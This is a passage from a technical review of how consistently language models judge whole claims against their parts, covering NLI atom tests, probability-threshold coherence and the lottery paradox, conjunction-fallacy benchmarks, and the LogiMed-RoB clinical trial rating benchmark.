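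That match does not prove that the extra option is the cause. A critical atom always has the same direction as the full example, so a model that judged the update without considering the hypothesis would score the same on both. Updates in δ-NLI contain patterns that reveal the label, and Srikanth and Rudinger warn that these may have inflated the scores of the two trained models. In an earlier paper, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), they concluded that a model able to guess the label without the context may still use the context. GPT-4o had no specific training on δ-SNLI, but it may also be swayed by an update that sounds negative.

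Some of the apparent errors may come from mistakes in the reference labels. If the researcher who rated the sub-claims misjudged one, a model that judged it correctly would be marked wrong on that sub-claim and right on the hypothesis.

The 75.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of unsound reasoning. The evidence would be stronger if a model answered "less" for an example's only valid atom and "more" for the whole hypothesis, since neither a different threshold nor the effect of another atom could explain that. Researchers could also rerun the test with the same answer options for atoms and whole hypotheses, either by forcing a choice on critical atoms or by allowing "none" everywhere.

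Studies of newer models have found the opposite gap, in which models get the parts right and the conclusion wrong. In *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark that generates defeasible reasoning problems, several models identified that an update weakened a hypothesis but did not revise their conclusion. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Çalık and colleagues, 2026) divides defeasible reasoning into twelve tasks that a program can score. Frontier models got substantial parts of the answers right without completing the task, and they did worse on problems with longer chains of dependence. These failures are harder to attribute to labels or answer options, because a model that has identified that the evidence weakens a conclusion has the information it needs to revise it.

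### Inferential consistency

Researchers can also compare examples that share a critical atom. Srikanth and Rudinger give two that depend on the atom "The people are friends." In one, two men are cooking, and the update is that a picture of them is on the fridge, which supports friendship. In the other, two middle-aged men are talking, and the update is that one of them has just won a golf tournament and is being interviewed, which counts against it. A model that understands what makes people likely to be friends should get both right, and one that does not might get both wrong. Getting only one right would suggest that the model's understanding depends on the context.

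To find such examples, the researchers grouped critical atoms that mean the same thing. They put two atoms in the same group if a program rated their meanings as similar and an NLI model predicted that each entails the other. This gave 349 groups. The largest groups include "The others are friends of the person," with 21 examples, and "The person is a man," with 20.

Inferential consistency is the probability that a model is right on both or wrong on both of two examples from the same group. Let θ be the model's accuracy on the full examples in a group. The chance that two draws from the group are both right is θ², and the chance that both are wrong is (1 - θ)². Averaging over groups gives:

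I = E[θ²] + E[(1 - θ)²]

In the following invented case, two models each answer 8 of 10 examples correctly:

| Group | Examples | Model A right | Model B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people are friends. | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| The person is a man. | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| The people are tall. | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Model A gets everything right in two groups and everything wrong in the third, so θ is always 1 or 0 and its inferential consistency is 100%. Model B has θ = 0.75 in the two larger groups, which gives 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 for each, and θ = 1 in the smallest. Weighting the groups by size, its score is (4 × 0.625 + 4 × 0.625 + 2 × 1) ÷ 10 = 70%. The two models are equally accurate, but Model B scores lower because it gets some items right and others wrong within the same group.

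The scores of the eight real models range from 74.5 for Llama-3-8B to 88.7 for GPT-4o. Srikanth and Rudinger take them to indicate how well the models have absorbed the facts the dataset tests. They trace some of the inconsistency to contexts that need more background knowledge. Several models failed to infer that people with long legs who step across several logs at once are probably tall. All of them made the inference when the people could easily touch the top of a train.

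### Does the score measure more than accuracy?

A model can get a high score even if its errors are unrelated to the facts. If it is right on 92.6% of examples and its errors fall at random, it will usually be right on both examples in a pair. The reported scores are meaningful only when compared with that baseline. Srikanth and Rudinger do not calculate it, so the derivation below is separate from their analysis.

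Suppose a model is right on every example with the same probability μ, and its errors are independent. In a group of n examples, θ has mean μ and variance μ(1 - μ)/n. The mean of a square is the squared mean plus the variance, so:

E[θ²] = μ² + μ(1 - μ)/n

E[(1 - θ)²] = (1 - μ)² + μ(1 - μ)/n

The expected score for the group is the sum of the two:

μ² + (1 - μ)² + 2μ(1 - μ)/n

The last term appears because the formula for I lets the same example be drawn twice, and an example always agrees with itself, so a group with one example scores 100% whatever the model answers.

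Now weight each group by its share of the N examples, n/N. The n cancels in the last term, and each of the B groups contributes 2μ(1 - μ)/N. The expected score over all groups is:

μ² + (1 - μ)² + 2μ(1 - μ)B/N

The last column of this table shows the formula's result in percent, with B = 349, N = 1,761 and μ set to each model's accuracy on full examples.

| Model | Accuracy | Reported inferential consistency | Expected with independent errors |
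|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 81.5 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.3 | 76.5 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| RoBERTa | 87.4 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.0 | 83.5 | 83.1 |
| DeBERTa | 91.1 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o | 92.6 | 88.7 | 89.0 |

Every reported score is within half a point of the value expected if errors were random, and the models rank in the same order on consistency as on accuracy. If we exclude pairs that compare an example with itself, GPT-4o's score implies that two examples with the same critical atom agree about 85.9% of the time, compared with 86.3% for two examples picked at random. These figures suggest that knowing GPT-4o got one example about friendship right barely helps predict whether it will get the next one right.

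The calculation depends on assumptions that may not hold exactly:

- **Weights.** Srikanth and Rudinger do not state whether large groups count for more than small ones. If all groups counted equally, the small ones would pull the expected scores up, and the reported scores would fall below them.
- **Shared examples.** A third of the examples have several critical atoms, and the researchers divide the weight of each among its groups. Allowing for this lowers the expected score by roughly half a point for GPT-4o and one point for Llama-3-8B, which would leave a little room for errors that follow the facts.
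- **Equal difficulty.** Some examples are harder than others. If the hard ones share critical atoms, the score rises above the baseline, which is the effect that the measure is supposed to detect.

The close match in the table is therefore partly luck. But only the second adjustment works in the measure's favour, and it is small.

The formula itself can detect clustered errors. Srikanth and Rudinger adapted it from *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024), where each group contains rewordings of a single problem. That paper also gives the lowest possible score at a given accuracy, μ² + (1 - μ)², which is the baseline above without its last term. On reworded δ-SNLI updates, RoBERTa was 84.6% accurate and scored 90.1. With about eight rewordings per problem, independent errors would give a score of about 77.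 The higher score reflects RoBERTa's tendency to get all versions of a problem right or all of them wrong.

Examples that share a critical atom have much less in common than rewordings do. The examples about long legs and the top of the train both concern height, but they require different background knowledge. A model's knowledge about tall people may not be a single fact that is either present or missing, and its errors would then look independent across contexts.

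Two opposite effects on the score could also cancel out. A model that leans towards answering "more" will be right on a group's strengtheners and wrong on its weakeners, which lowers the score. Differences in what the model knows would raise it. Comparing strengtheners only with strengtheners, and weakeners only with weakeners, would remove the effect of the lean towards "more".

The groups may also be narrower than the friendship example suggests. The 1,761 examples come from 193 pairs of premise and hypothesis, with about 450 atoms in total. Unless the 349 groups overlap heavily, most contain one atom from one hypothesis, so their examples share a premise and differ only in the update. Testing whether a model understands friendship across situations would require more groups like the one with the cooks and the golfer, where the premise also changes.

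## Must a model that is unsure obey the same rules?

Under the strict rules, "entailed" means "true in every situation that fits the premise." Many judges use the word in a weaker sense, and a model may label an atom "entailed" when it is only treating the atom as very likely. If a verdict means high probability instead of certainty, a model must still obey some of the rules but can break others without making a mistake.

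Software often uses a cutoff to turn probabilities into verdicts. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if a model gives that option a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a person. A drop from 83% to 77% changes what the system does, although the model still gives the same option the highest probability.

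### How probable can the whole be?

In an invented example, the premise is "A man and a woman in sun hats are waiting with suitcases at an international departure gate," and the hypothesis is "The man and woman are a married couple flying abroad on holiday." The hypothesis has three atoms: the two are married to each other, they are flying abroad, and the trip is a holiday. If a model gives each atom a probability of 0.9, those probabilities set an upper and a lower limit on the probability of the whole hypothesis.

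Let p₁, …, pₙ be the probabilities of the atoms and Pr(H) the probability of the hypothesis, all given the premise. A valid atom is true whenever the hypothesis is true, so Pr(H) is at most the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ.

The lower limit depends on completeness. If the atoms are complete, the hypothesis can be false only when at least one atom is false. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and atom i is false with probability 1 − pᵢ, so:

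1 − Pr(H) ≤ (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)

Rearranging this gives the lower limit, which is zero if the sum comes out negative. Together, the two limits are:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ Pr(H) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

Adams and Levine state the lower limit on the probability of a valid argument's conclusion. The conclusion's uncertainty, meaning the probability that it is false, cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Here the atoms are the premises and the hypothesis is the conclusion. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, traces the idea to George Boole in 1854.

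For the couple at the gate, the lower limit is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 = 0.7 and the upper limit is 0.9. Suppose 100 couples fit the premise and each atom is false for ten of them. The hypothesis is true for 90 couples if all three atoms are false for the same ten, and for only 70 if each atom is false for a different ten. If the atoms are independent, the probability is 0.9³ = 0.729. Flying abroad and being on holiday tend to go together, which would raise the probability.

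In the umbrella example, exactly one of two women carries an umbrella, so each atom has a probability of about 0.5. The limits for the hypothesis that both carry one are therefore 0 and 0.5, and its actual probability is 0, the lower limit.

### Which rules survive a threshold?

Suppose a model accepts any claim with a probability of at least 0.75. Each of the three atoms about the couple has a probability of 0.9, so the model accepts all three. If the atoms are independent, the hypothesis has a probability of 0.729, so the model does not accept it. These four verdicts are coherent because a single set of probabilities produces all of them.

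A model that applies the same threshold to every claim cannot coherently accept a hypothesis and refuse one of its valid atoms. If the threshold is 0.75 and the hypothesis has at least that probability, so does every valid atom, and the model must accept them all. This is true for any threshold and however the atoms depend on one another. But a model that accepts hypotheses at a probability of 0.75 and atoms only at 0.95 could coherently accept a hypothesis and refuse one of its atoms.

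The same reasoning extends to all three labels. Suppose a model answers "entailment" if the probability that a statement is true is at least some threshold greater than one half, "contradiction" if the probability that it is false is at least that same threshold, and "neutral" otherwise. The table compares the rules under the two meanings of the labels, for atoms that are valid and complete.

| Rule | Labels report certainty | Labels report high probability |
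|---|---|---|
| If P entails H, P entails every atom. | Holds | Holds |
| If P contradicts an atom, P contradicts H. | Holds | Holds |
| If P is neutral towards H, P contradicts no atom. | Holds | Holds |
| If P entails every atom, P entails H. | Holds | Can fail |
| If P is neutral towards H, P is neutral towards at least one atom. | Holds | Can fail |
| If P contradicts H, there is at least one atom that P does not entail. | Holds | Can fail |
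| If P contradicts H, P contradicts at least one atom. | Can fail | Can fail |

An unsure model must still obey the rules that need only valid atoms. Every rule that relies on completeness can fail, because small doubts about the atoms add up to a larger doubt about the whole hypothesis.

How large that doubt can get depends on the threshold and the number of atoms. With a threshold of 0.75 and three atoms that each just reach it, the hypothesis can have a probability as low as 0.25. The model would then label every atom "entailment" and the hypothesis "contradiction," and still be coherent. Higher thresholds make this harder:

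| Threshold | Fewest atoms before H can be "contradiction" with every atom "entailment" | Fewest atoms before H can be impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 100 |

SNLI hypotheses have about three atoms each. If a model accepts an atom only when its probability is at least 0.9, a hypothesis whose three atoms are all accepted has a probability of at least 0.7. Uncertainty therefore can't justify calling that hypothesis false, though it could justify calling it neutral.

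### The lottery paradox

The case with 100 atoms is a well-known puzzle that the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961. *Epistemic Paradoxes*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents it with a lottery of 100 tickets, exactly one of which wins, and a person who believes anything with a probability of at least 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing, so the person believes of each one that it will lose. If the person may combine these beliefs, they believe that all 100 tickets will lose, which contradicts their belief that one will win.

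One way out is to stop believing claims that are less than certain. The other is to give up the principle that someone who rationally believes two claims may also believe them joined by "and." Kyburg gave up the principle, and the title of his 1970 paper, *Conjunctivitis*, mocks the habit of always combining beliefs. According to Makinson, Kyburg objected that requiring certainty would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world.

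The step from the whole to its parts still holds in the lottery. Whatever the threshold for belief, anyone who believes that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose has at least as much reason to believe that ticket 1 will lose. Makinson confirms that when belief means probability above a fixed threshold, we can still soundly infer from a single claim anything that follows from it.

In 1964, Makinson noticed a related puzzle in the preface of a mathematics textbook by Raymond Wilder. Wilder believed each statement in the book but apologised for the errors that surely remained. He was right to apologise, since a later reprint has three pages of corrections. The puzzle arises even without a numerical threshold, as long as the author knows that authors make mistakes. A model that checks a long document one claim at a time is in the same position. If it gives each of 300 independent claims a probability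 of 0.99, it should accept every one, yet the chance that the document contains no error is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Uncertainty is a weaker reason to tolerate inconsistent verdicts when a hypothesis has few atoms. Makinson remarks that the lottery example would be much less convincing with a dozen tickets than with Kyburg's original million. He suggests tolerating a known inconsistency only if it takes many beliefs to produce it and removing it would have serious drawbacks. A hypothesis with three atoms meets neither condition. Makinson also proposes a middle course, to keep combining claims but treat each combination as a loss of probability. The lower limit on the probability of the whole gives the largest possible loss. Three atoms guarantee that the whole reaches 0.75 if each has a probability of at least 1 − 0.25/3, or about 0.917. A tester could therefore set a stricter threshold for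 the atoms than for the hypothesis before deriving one verdict from the others.

Another response is to require more than high probability for belief. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) builds on a proposal by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. Under this proposal, a belief's probability must stay above the threshold after the believer learns any claim that they do not already disbelieve. The lottery beliefs fail this condition. The chance that tickets 1 and 2 both lose is 0.98, which is below the threshold of 0.99, so the person does not disbelieve that one of the two will win. But learning that one of them will win would cut the chance that ticket 1 loses to 0.5. The belief that ticket 1 will lose is therefore unstable, so the paradox does not arise.

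Language models often fail this condition too. Dies and colleagues trained programs to read probabilities from the internal activity of 12 models, then calculated how often a belief stays above the threshold when the model also considers another claim it does not reject. In the median model, the average belief about where a city is stayed above the threshold for 88% of these added claims, and the average belief about which illness a drug treats did so for 71%. At least 29% of that model's medical beliefs must therefore have failed to stay above the threshold for some added claim, so a tester who counted only stable beliefs would have to discard many of the claims that models accept.

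### What uncertainty does to the SNLI scores

Uncertainty is a poor explanation for GPT-4o's violations of the entailment rule in Srikanth and Rudinger's test, because the rule holds at any probability threshold. The exception arises because the model itself judges which atoms the hypothesis entails, and it may count an atom as entailed when the atom is only highly probable. Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 0.9 given the premise, and the atom has a probability of 0.9 given the hypothesis. The atom's probability given the premise can then be as low as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so a model with a threshold of 0.9 would accept the first two entailments and reject the third. This cannot happen when an atom strictly follows from the hypothesis, as "There is a chef" follows from "A chef is preparing food." Most atoms are plain fragments of this kind, so the exception probably explains few of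 the failures.

Uncertainty is a better explanation for the failures on contradiction. If three atoms are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, the hypothesis has a probability of 0.125. A model with a threshold of 0.75 would label every atom neutral and the hypothesis a contradiction. This breaks the contradiction rule, although the probabilities are coherent. Uncertainty is therefore another possible explanation for GPT-4o's many failures on "contradiction" verdicts.

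Srikanth and Rudinger collected labels, so we cannot tell from their results how many failures have this cause. A researcher could find out by asking the model for the probability of the hypothesis and of each atom, then counting only the answers that fall outside the two limits. Other rules of probability, such as the law of total probability, can also help detect errors in these numbers.

### Inference with the word "probably"

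Giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone breaks the upper limit, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Three studies from 2026 tested language models for it in different ways.

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about sentences with words such as "probably," "might" and "must." They used 14,320 prompts covering ten valid patterns of inference and three invalid ones. For instance, it is valid to infer that something is possible because it is probable, but not the reverse. They take "probably" to mean a probability of at least 0.5, a threshold like the ones above.

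Some models answer "yes" to nearly everything, so Hasan and colleagues score each model on its weaker side. They calculate its accuracy on questions where the right answer is "yes" and on questions where it is "no," giving valid and invalid inferences equal weight, and take the lower figure as its competence floor:

Floor = min(accuracy when "yes" is right, accuracy when "no" is right)

Guessing by coin flip would give a floor of 0.5, and always giving the same answer would give a floor of 0. The small model Qwen3-0.6B was 54.8% accurate overall but had a floor of 0.095, because it almost always answered "yes." Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, and the highest was 0.675, for Gemma 4 31B.

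For the best models, much of the shortfall comes from negation. Half of the questions are negative, such as "Is it false that…?" Gemma 4 31B was right on about 98% of the positive questions, whether the inference was valid or not, but on only 37% of the negative questions about invalid inferences. With positive questions alone, its floor would be 0.977, and Claude Opus 4.7's would rise from 0.570 to 0.870. The wording "Does it not follow that…?" was especially hard, with an average accuracy of 29%. In ordinary speech that phrase can invite agreement, so some of these errors are weak evidence about how models handle probability. Most of the weaker models do badly even without the negative questions, since only ten of the 29 would have a floor above 0.5 on positive questions.

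Two of the patterns test the link between a whole and its parts. In the valid one, Savir and Ashwin will probably both be at a party, and the model must say whether it is probable that one of them will be there. In the invalid one, which Hasan and colleagues name "conjunctivitis" after Kyburg's paper, Savir will probably be there and Ashwin will probably be there, and the model must say whether it is probable that both will. The right answer is "no," because two events that each have a probability of 0.6 can have a joint probability as low as 0.2.

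Each pattern comes in two versions. The table gives the percentage of right answers to the positive questions.

| Model | Both probable, so the first person is | Both probable, so the second person is | Rejects combining: two people, one event | Rejects combining: one person, two activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 56 |
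| GPT-5.4-mini | 23 | 66 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen3-14B | 90 | 98 | 100 | 4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of 29 models | 85 | 89 | 52 | 39 |

On average, models were much better at accepting the valid inference from whole to part than at rejecting the invalid one from parts to whole. But a model that always says "yes" gets every valid inference right, as Qwen3-0.6B shows, so the two results need to be read together. GPT-5.4-mini made the opposite mistake. It correctly refused to infer that both people would probably come from the fact that each probably would, but when told that both probably would, it usually denied that the first probably would. That answer is incoherent whatever probability threshold is used for "probably".

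The version with one person and two activities may be unfair to the models. One such prompt says that Savir will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation. If the presentation is part of the event, Savir cannot give it without attending, so doing both is as probable as giving the presentation. The inference is then valid, so "yes" is the right answer. This reading could explain some of the fall from 96% to 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 100% to 4% for Qwen3-14B.

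Hasan and colleagues turned off written reasoning wherever a model allowed it and read only the first word of each answer, so their results, like the SNLI scores, describe quick judgments. They tested only English and had no human scores for comparison.

### Asking for numbers

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models for probabilities from 0 to 100, with each question in a separate message. They tested the conjunction rule on five models. In English, Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never gave "A and B" a higher probability than A. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. The test had only ten sets of questions per language. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 comparisons, so Mistral Large's 10% would be two violations.

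The same five models did much worse when tested on whether their probabilities followed the strength of the evidence. Cho and Koshiyama wrote scenarios with four levels of evidence for or against an outcome, so that its probability should rise or fall with each level. They report that the models' probabilities moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of the steps. The English figures range from 28% to 33%, and the 47% comes from Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese. Random guessing would get about half of the steps wrong, so even the English rates are high.

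The two results measure different things, however. Breaking the conjunction rule is incoherent whatever the judge believes. A reversal is an error only if the evidence gets stronger at each step, and whether it does is a judgment about content, like the labels on the updates in δ-SNLI. A model that sees little difference between two neighbouring steps could also reverse them by chance. Cho and Koshiyama think the gap arises because the conjunction rule needs a single comparison, while the evidence test needs consistent updating over several steps.

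Their main experiment reveals another problem with calculating the limits. In 60 everyday scenarios, they asked models for the probability that a plan would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. The two answers should total 100%, but GPT-5.4's added up to about 110% on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to about 92%. Calculating the lower limit involves adding up one uncertainty for each atom, so such errors accumulate. If a model overstates by ten points the chance that each of three atoms is false, the calculated limit falls by thirty points.

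### The Jev study

Imperatrice and colleagues tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that makes quick choices for other software and returns probabilities instead of text. In their conjunction task, Jev had to choose whether it was more probable that a person has a certain job or that the person has that job and also belongs to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to a famous version of this problem from psychology. In an edited version, it chose wrongly in all 500 responses, with an average confidence of about 95%.

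The 1,000 responses cover only two questions, so they show how stable Jev's answers are but not how often it breaks the rule in general. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more scenarios that varied in subject, wording and language, and collected 500 responses to each. Jev was wrong in 54% of the 15,000 responses, slightly worse than a coin flip, but its answers were far from random. It was always right in 11 scenarios and always wrong in nine. In two others, its accuracy was 0% with one statement first and 100% with the other first.

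Random noise cannot explain errors that recur 500 times out of 500. Familiarity might, since the famous problem may have been in Jev's training data. But the study does not establish this, and Jev was also perfect on 11 of the new scenarios.

The format of the question may also matter. When the two statements appear side by side, a reader can take "She works in a bank" to mean that she works in a bank and is not an activist, just as "some of the children" suggests "not all of them." On that reading, the longer statement can be more probable. Cho and Koshiyama's separate questions do not prompt this comparison, which could be one reason their violation rates are so much lower. Asking Jev for the probability of each statement separately would show how much of the 54% comes from the format.

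## Do newer models fail on longer and more expert judgments?

Newer models still give overall judgments that do not match their own answers to smaller questions. The fullest evidence comes from medicine, where Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, rated clinical trials on five aspects. All five ratings matched its detailed answers in only 46.75% of assessments. But one aspect accounts for most of the mismatches, and a scoring error may explain some of them.

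Researchers have also split longer judgments into parts in studies of fact-checking and clinical note review. Most of these studies measure whether splitting makes the final verdict more accurate, not whether that verdict agrees with the model's judgments of the parts.

### How medical reviewers rate a trial

A clinical trial can give a misleading result if, for example, many patients drop out or the staff know who is getting the drug. Reviewers call this danger the risk of bias. They rate it with a tool called RoB 2, which Cochrane (2019), an organisation that reviews medical evidence, explains in its guidance. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, describe three steps:

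1. The reviewer answers a series of fairly factual "signalling questions," such as whether participants knew which treatment they were getting. Some questions apply only after certain answers to earlier ones.
2. For each of five areas, called domains, a decision map turns the answers into a proposed rating of "low," "some concerns" or "high."
3. The overall rating is the worst of the five domain ratings, although "some concerns" in several domains can justify an overall "high."

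The answers to the signalling questions work like atom verdicts, and the domain rating works like a verdict on the whole. The rating that the map derives from the answers, here called the "implied rating", works like an induced label.

However, experts chose the maps from signalling questions to domain ratings, whereas the entailment rule for SNLI follows logically from what the labels mean. Reviewers may also depart from the maps. Cochrane calls the map for one domain "only a suggested decision tree," and Higgins and colleagues ask reviewers to check each proposed rating and explain any change. A rating that differs from the implied one may therefore be a considered judgment rather than a contradiction.

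### What the medical test measures

*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* introduces LogiMed-RoB, a benchmark that uses these rules to test ten language models. The main part has 626 assessments of results from 201 trials, with 22 signalling questions in each. For every domain, the researchers compare each model's direct rating with the rating implied by its answers to the signalling questions.

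In the paper's worked examples, the model answers the questions and then rates the domain in the same response, so it can use its answers when choosing the rating. The models in Srikanth and Rudinger's test answered each question separately. LogiMed-RoB is therefore a more direct test of whether a model can combine its judgments. But its prompts explain only how to answer the questions and leave out the decision maps, so a model must have learned the maps in training. A mismatch may show only that it hasn't learned them.

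The paper also reports "atomic consistency," which measures whether a model answers "not applicable" exactly when a question does not apply. It does not measure whether the model's answers on the atoms agree with its verdict on the whole. In one example, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "no information" when asked for evidence that missing data had not biased the result. The next question applies only after "no" or "probably no," so Gemini should have answered "not applicable," but it answered "probably no." Overall, Gemini followed 98.88% of the rules for when to answer "not applicable."

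For the overall rating, the prompt supplies the five domain ratings and the model only has to combine them. All ten models chose the worst of the five at least 94% of the time. Some of the exceptions may be legitimate. In the paper's example of a violation, Gemini had rated four domains "some concerns" and one "low" but rated the trial "high" overall, which Higgins and colleagues explicitly allow.

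### One domain causes most of the loss

The table gives results for three models, in percent. The five domain rows show how often the direct rating matched the implied one. The full chain also requires the model to follow every skipping rule and choose the expected overall rating. The two rows of products are this report's own calculations from the domain rates.

| | GPT 5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
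|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | 80.67 | 88.67 | 95.13 |
| Deviations from the intended treatment | 48.24 | 55.34 | 58.48 |
| Missing outcome data | 81.15 | 88.03 | 87.91 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 95.84 | 85.90 | 97.47 |
| Selection of the reported result | 87.38 | 78.16 | 99.10 |
| Average over domains | 78.65 | 79.22 | 87.61 |
| All five domains match | 28.12 | 31.72 | 46.75 |
| Product of the five rates | 26.4 | 29.0 | 47.2 |
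| Product without the deviations domain | 54.8 | 52.4 | 80.8 |
| Full chain | 23.80 | 29.94 | 45.13 |

Gemini's ratings match its answers in 87.61% of domains but in all five domains only 46.75% of the time. If mismatches in different domains were independent, the chance that all five match would be the product of the five rates:

0.951 × 0.585 × 0.879 × 0.975 × 0.991 ≈ 0.47

This is almost exactly the observed figure. Most of the loss comes from the domain on deviations from the intended treatment. If Gemini had matched every time in that domain, the product would be about 0.81.

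Bounds on the joint probability lead to the same conclusion without assuming independence. Given Gemini's five rates, all five domains could match in between 38.1% and 58.5% of assessments. The upper bound is Gemini's rate in the deviations domain, so perfect scores on the other four would not have raised the result above 58.5%. GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also do worst in that domain, but their rates in the others are lower overall than Gemini's.

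The paper attributes the low full-chain scores to a "catastrophic" compounding of errors and contrasts Gemini's 98.88% on skipping rules with its 45.13% on the full chain, although the two figures measure different things. The researchers scored Gemini on 554 assessments, which implies that all five domains matched in 259 and that 250 passed the full chain, so skipping errors and unexpected overall ratings removed only nine more. Skipping errors matter more for weaker models such as Llama 3.3 70B, which broke at least one skipping rule in every assessment and scored zero on the full chain.

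Gemini's score also leaves out 72 assessments where it gave no usable output. If all of those had failed, its full-chain score would fall to about 40%. The researchers ran each model only once, so the results don't show which disagreements were random and which would recur.

### Is the worst domain scored correctly?

The paper's example from the deviations domain raises doubts about the scoring. Gemini answered that patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment, that the trial had caused no departures from the planned treatment, and that the analysis was appropriate. It rated the risk "low." According to the paper, those answers imply "some concerns," so the rating counts as a mismatch.

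Cochrane's table gives a different result. It splits the domain into two parts:

- If patients or staff knew the treatment but no departures arose from the trial, the first part is "low."
- If the analysis was appropriate, the second part is "low."

When both parts are "low," the domain is "low" too. Gemini's rating therefore followed from its answers under the official table.

It is unclear whether the program that scored all the assessments contains the same mistake as this explanation. If it does, the mistake could affect many of them, because researchers often cannot hide the treatment from patients in trials of surgery or talking therapy. Even if all of Gemini's mismatches in this domain were scoring errors, mismatches in the other four domains would still limit the share of fully matching assessments to about 81%.

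In this domain, the implied ratings matched the human reviewers' ratings 67.5% of the time, while Gemini's direct ratings matched them 56.1% of the time. This is evidence against blaming the scoring, but a map stricter than the official one could also match the reviewers better if they tended to be strict. Rescoring the existing answers with Cochrane's table would settle the question without running any model again.

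### Which rating is more accurate?

In Srikanth and Rudinger's test, induced labels were less accurate than direct verdicts for all six models. LogiMed-RoB shows the opposite. Across all domains, Gemini's implied ratings matched the reviewers' ratings 70.8% of the time, and its direct ratings matched 67.9% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 66.2% and 61.2%, and for GPT 5.1 they were nearly equal. Of the eight models compared, Qwen3 32B had the largest gap in favor of implied ratings, at 58.4% to 34.9%.

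The difference probably comes from how the reference labels were produced. SNLI's labels come from people who judged the whole sentence at once. Under RoB 2, reviewers are meant to answer the signalling questions and then consult the map, so applying the map to a model's answers imitates the process that produced the reference rating. Splitting a judgment into parts should help more when the reference label was itself derived from those parts.

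The paper also concludes that strong models often give the right domain rating while their answers imply a wrong one, but its counts conflict with its agreement figures. For Gemini, it reports that exactly one of the two ratings was correct in 805 of 2,769 cases (29%). The ratings must differ in all of those cases, yet the reported agreement rate of 87.61% means they differed in only about 343 cases overall (12%). The counts therefore cannot support the conclusion unless the researchers used a different comparison for them.

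In a separate part of LogiMed-RoB, models select sentences from a trial report as evidence and then give a rating. A correct rating counts as a "blind guess" if the model's sentences have an overlap below 0.8 with those the reviewers quoted. Blind guesses made up 35.5% of Gemini's responses, but the standard is strict. If the reviewers quoted one sentence and a model picks it plus a second, the overlap is only 0.5. In one example about missing data, the reviewers quoted a sentence on how many patients the trial would recruit, while Gemini chose two sentences on how the analysis handled missing data, which seem at least as relevant. This part of the benchmark measures agreement with the reviewers' quotations and does not compare a whole verdict with verdicts on its parts.

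### Accepting a claim when one part is false

Fact-checkers often face claims in which the main point is true but a less obvious part is false. Suppose someone claims that a drug reduced pain, and reduced it more in older patients than in younger ones. A report may state directly that the drug reduced pain, while the reader has to compare two figures to see that the claim about age is false.

Liu and colleagues built about 200 such claims for each of three kinds of evidence: clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. They started from a true claim and had a model draw up a graph of simple facts, relationships between those facts, and conclusions. They then falsified one relationship or conclusion but kept the simple facts intact. All eight commercial models they tested were worse at rejecting these claims than at rejecting ordinary false ones. The gap was often largest on charts,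 as these percentages show:

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Harder false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9 | 92.5 | 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6 | 94.8 | 83.1 |
| o4-mini | 78.9 | 87.8 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6 | 87.3 | 60.6 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected more of the harder claims, but they also rejected nearly half of the true ones. Their apparent strength may come from a general tendency to reject claims about charts.

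Liu and colleagues conclude that models check the most prominent part of a claim and accept the rest. Models might instead check every part but misjudge the difficult one. This second explanation fits another of their experiments, in which listing the relevant simple facts did not consistently help models, but explaining how those facts combine did. The style of the claims may also matter, because models accepted true claims built the same way more often than ordinary true claims.

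The study measures accuracy rather than consistency, because the models never judged the false part separately. Asking about that part would show whether a model that accepts the whole claim also accepts the false part, which would be consistent but wrong, or rejects it, which would be logically inconsistent.

Asking Gemini 3 Flash to list the sub-claims first did not make it better at telling true claims from false ones. Listing them strengthened whichever rule the model was following. When the rule was to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part, the model became stricter and rejected more false claims but also more true ones. When the rule was to accept anything the evidence did not contradict, it became more lenient.

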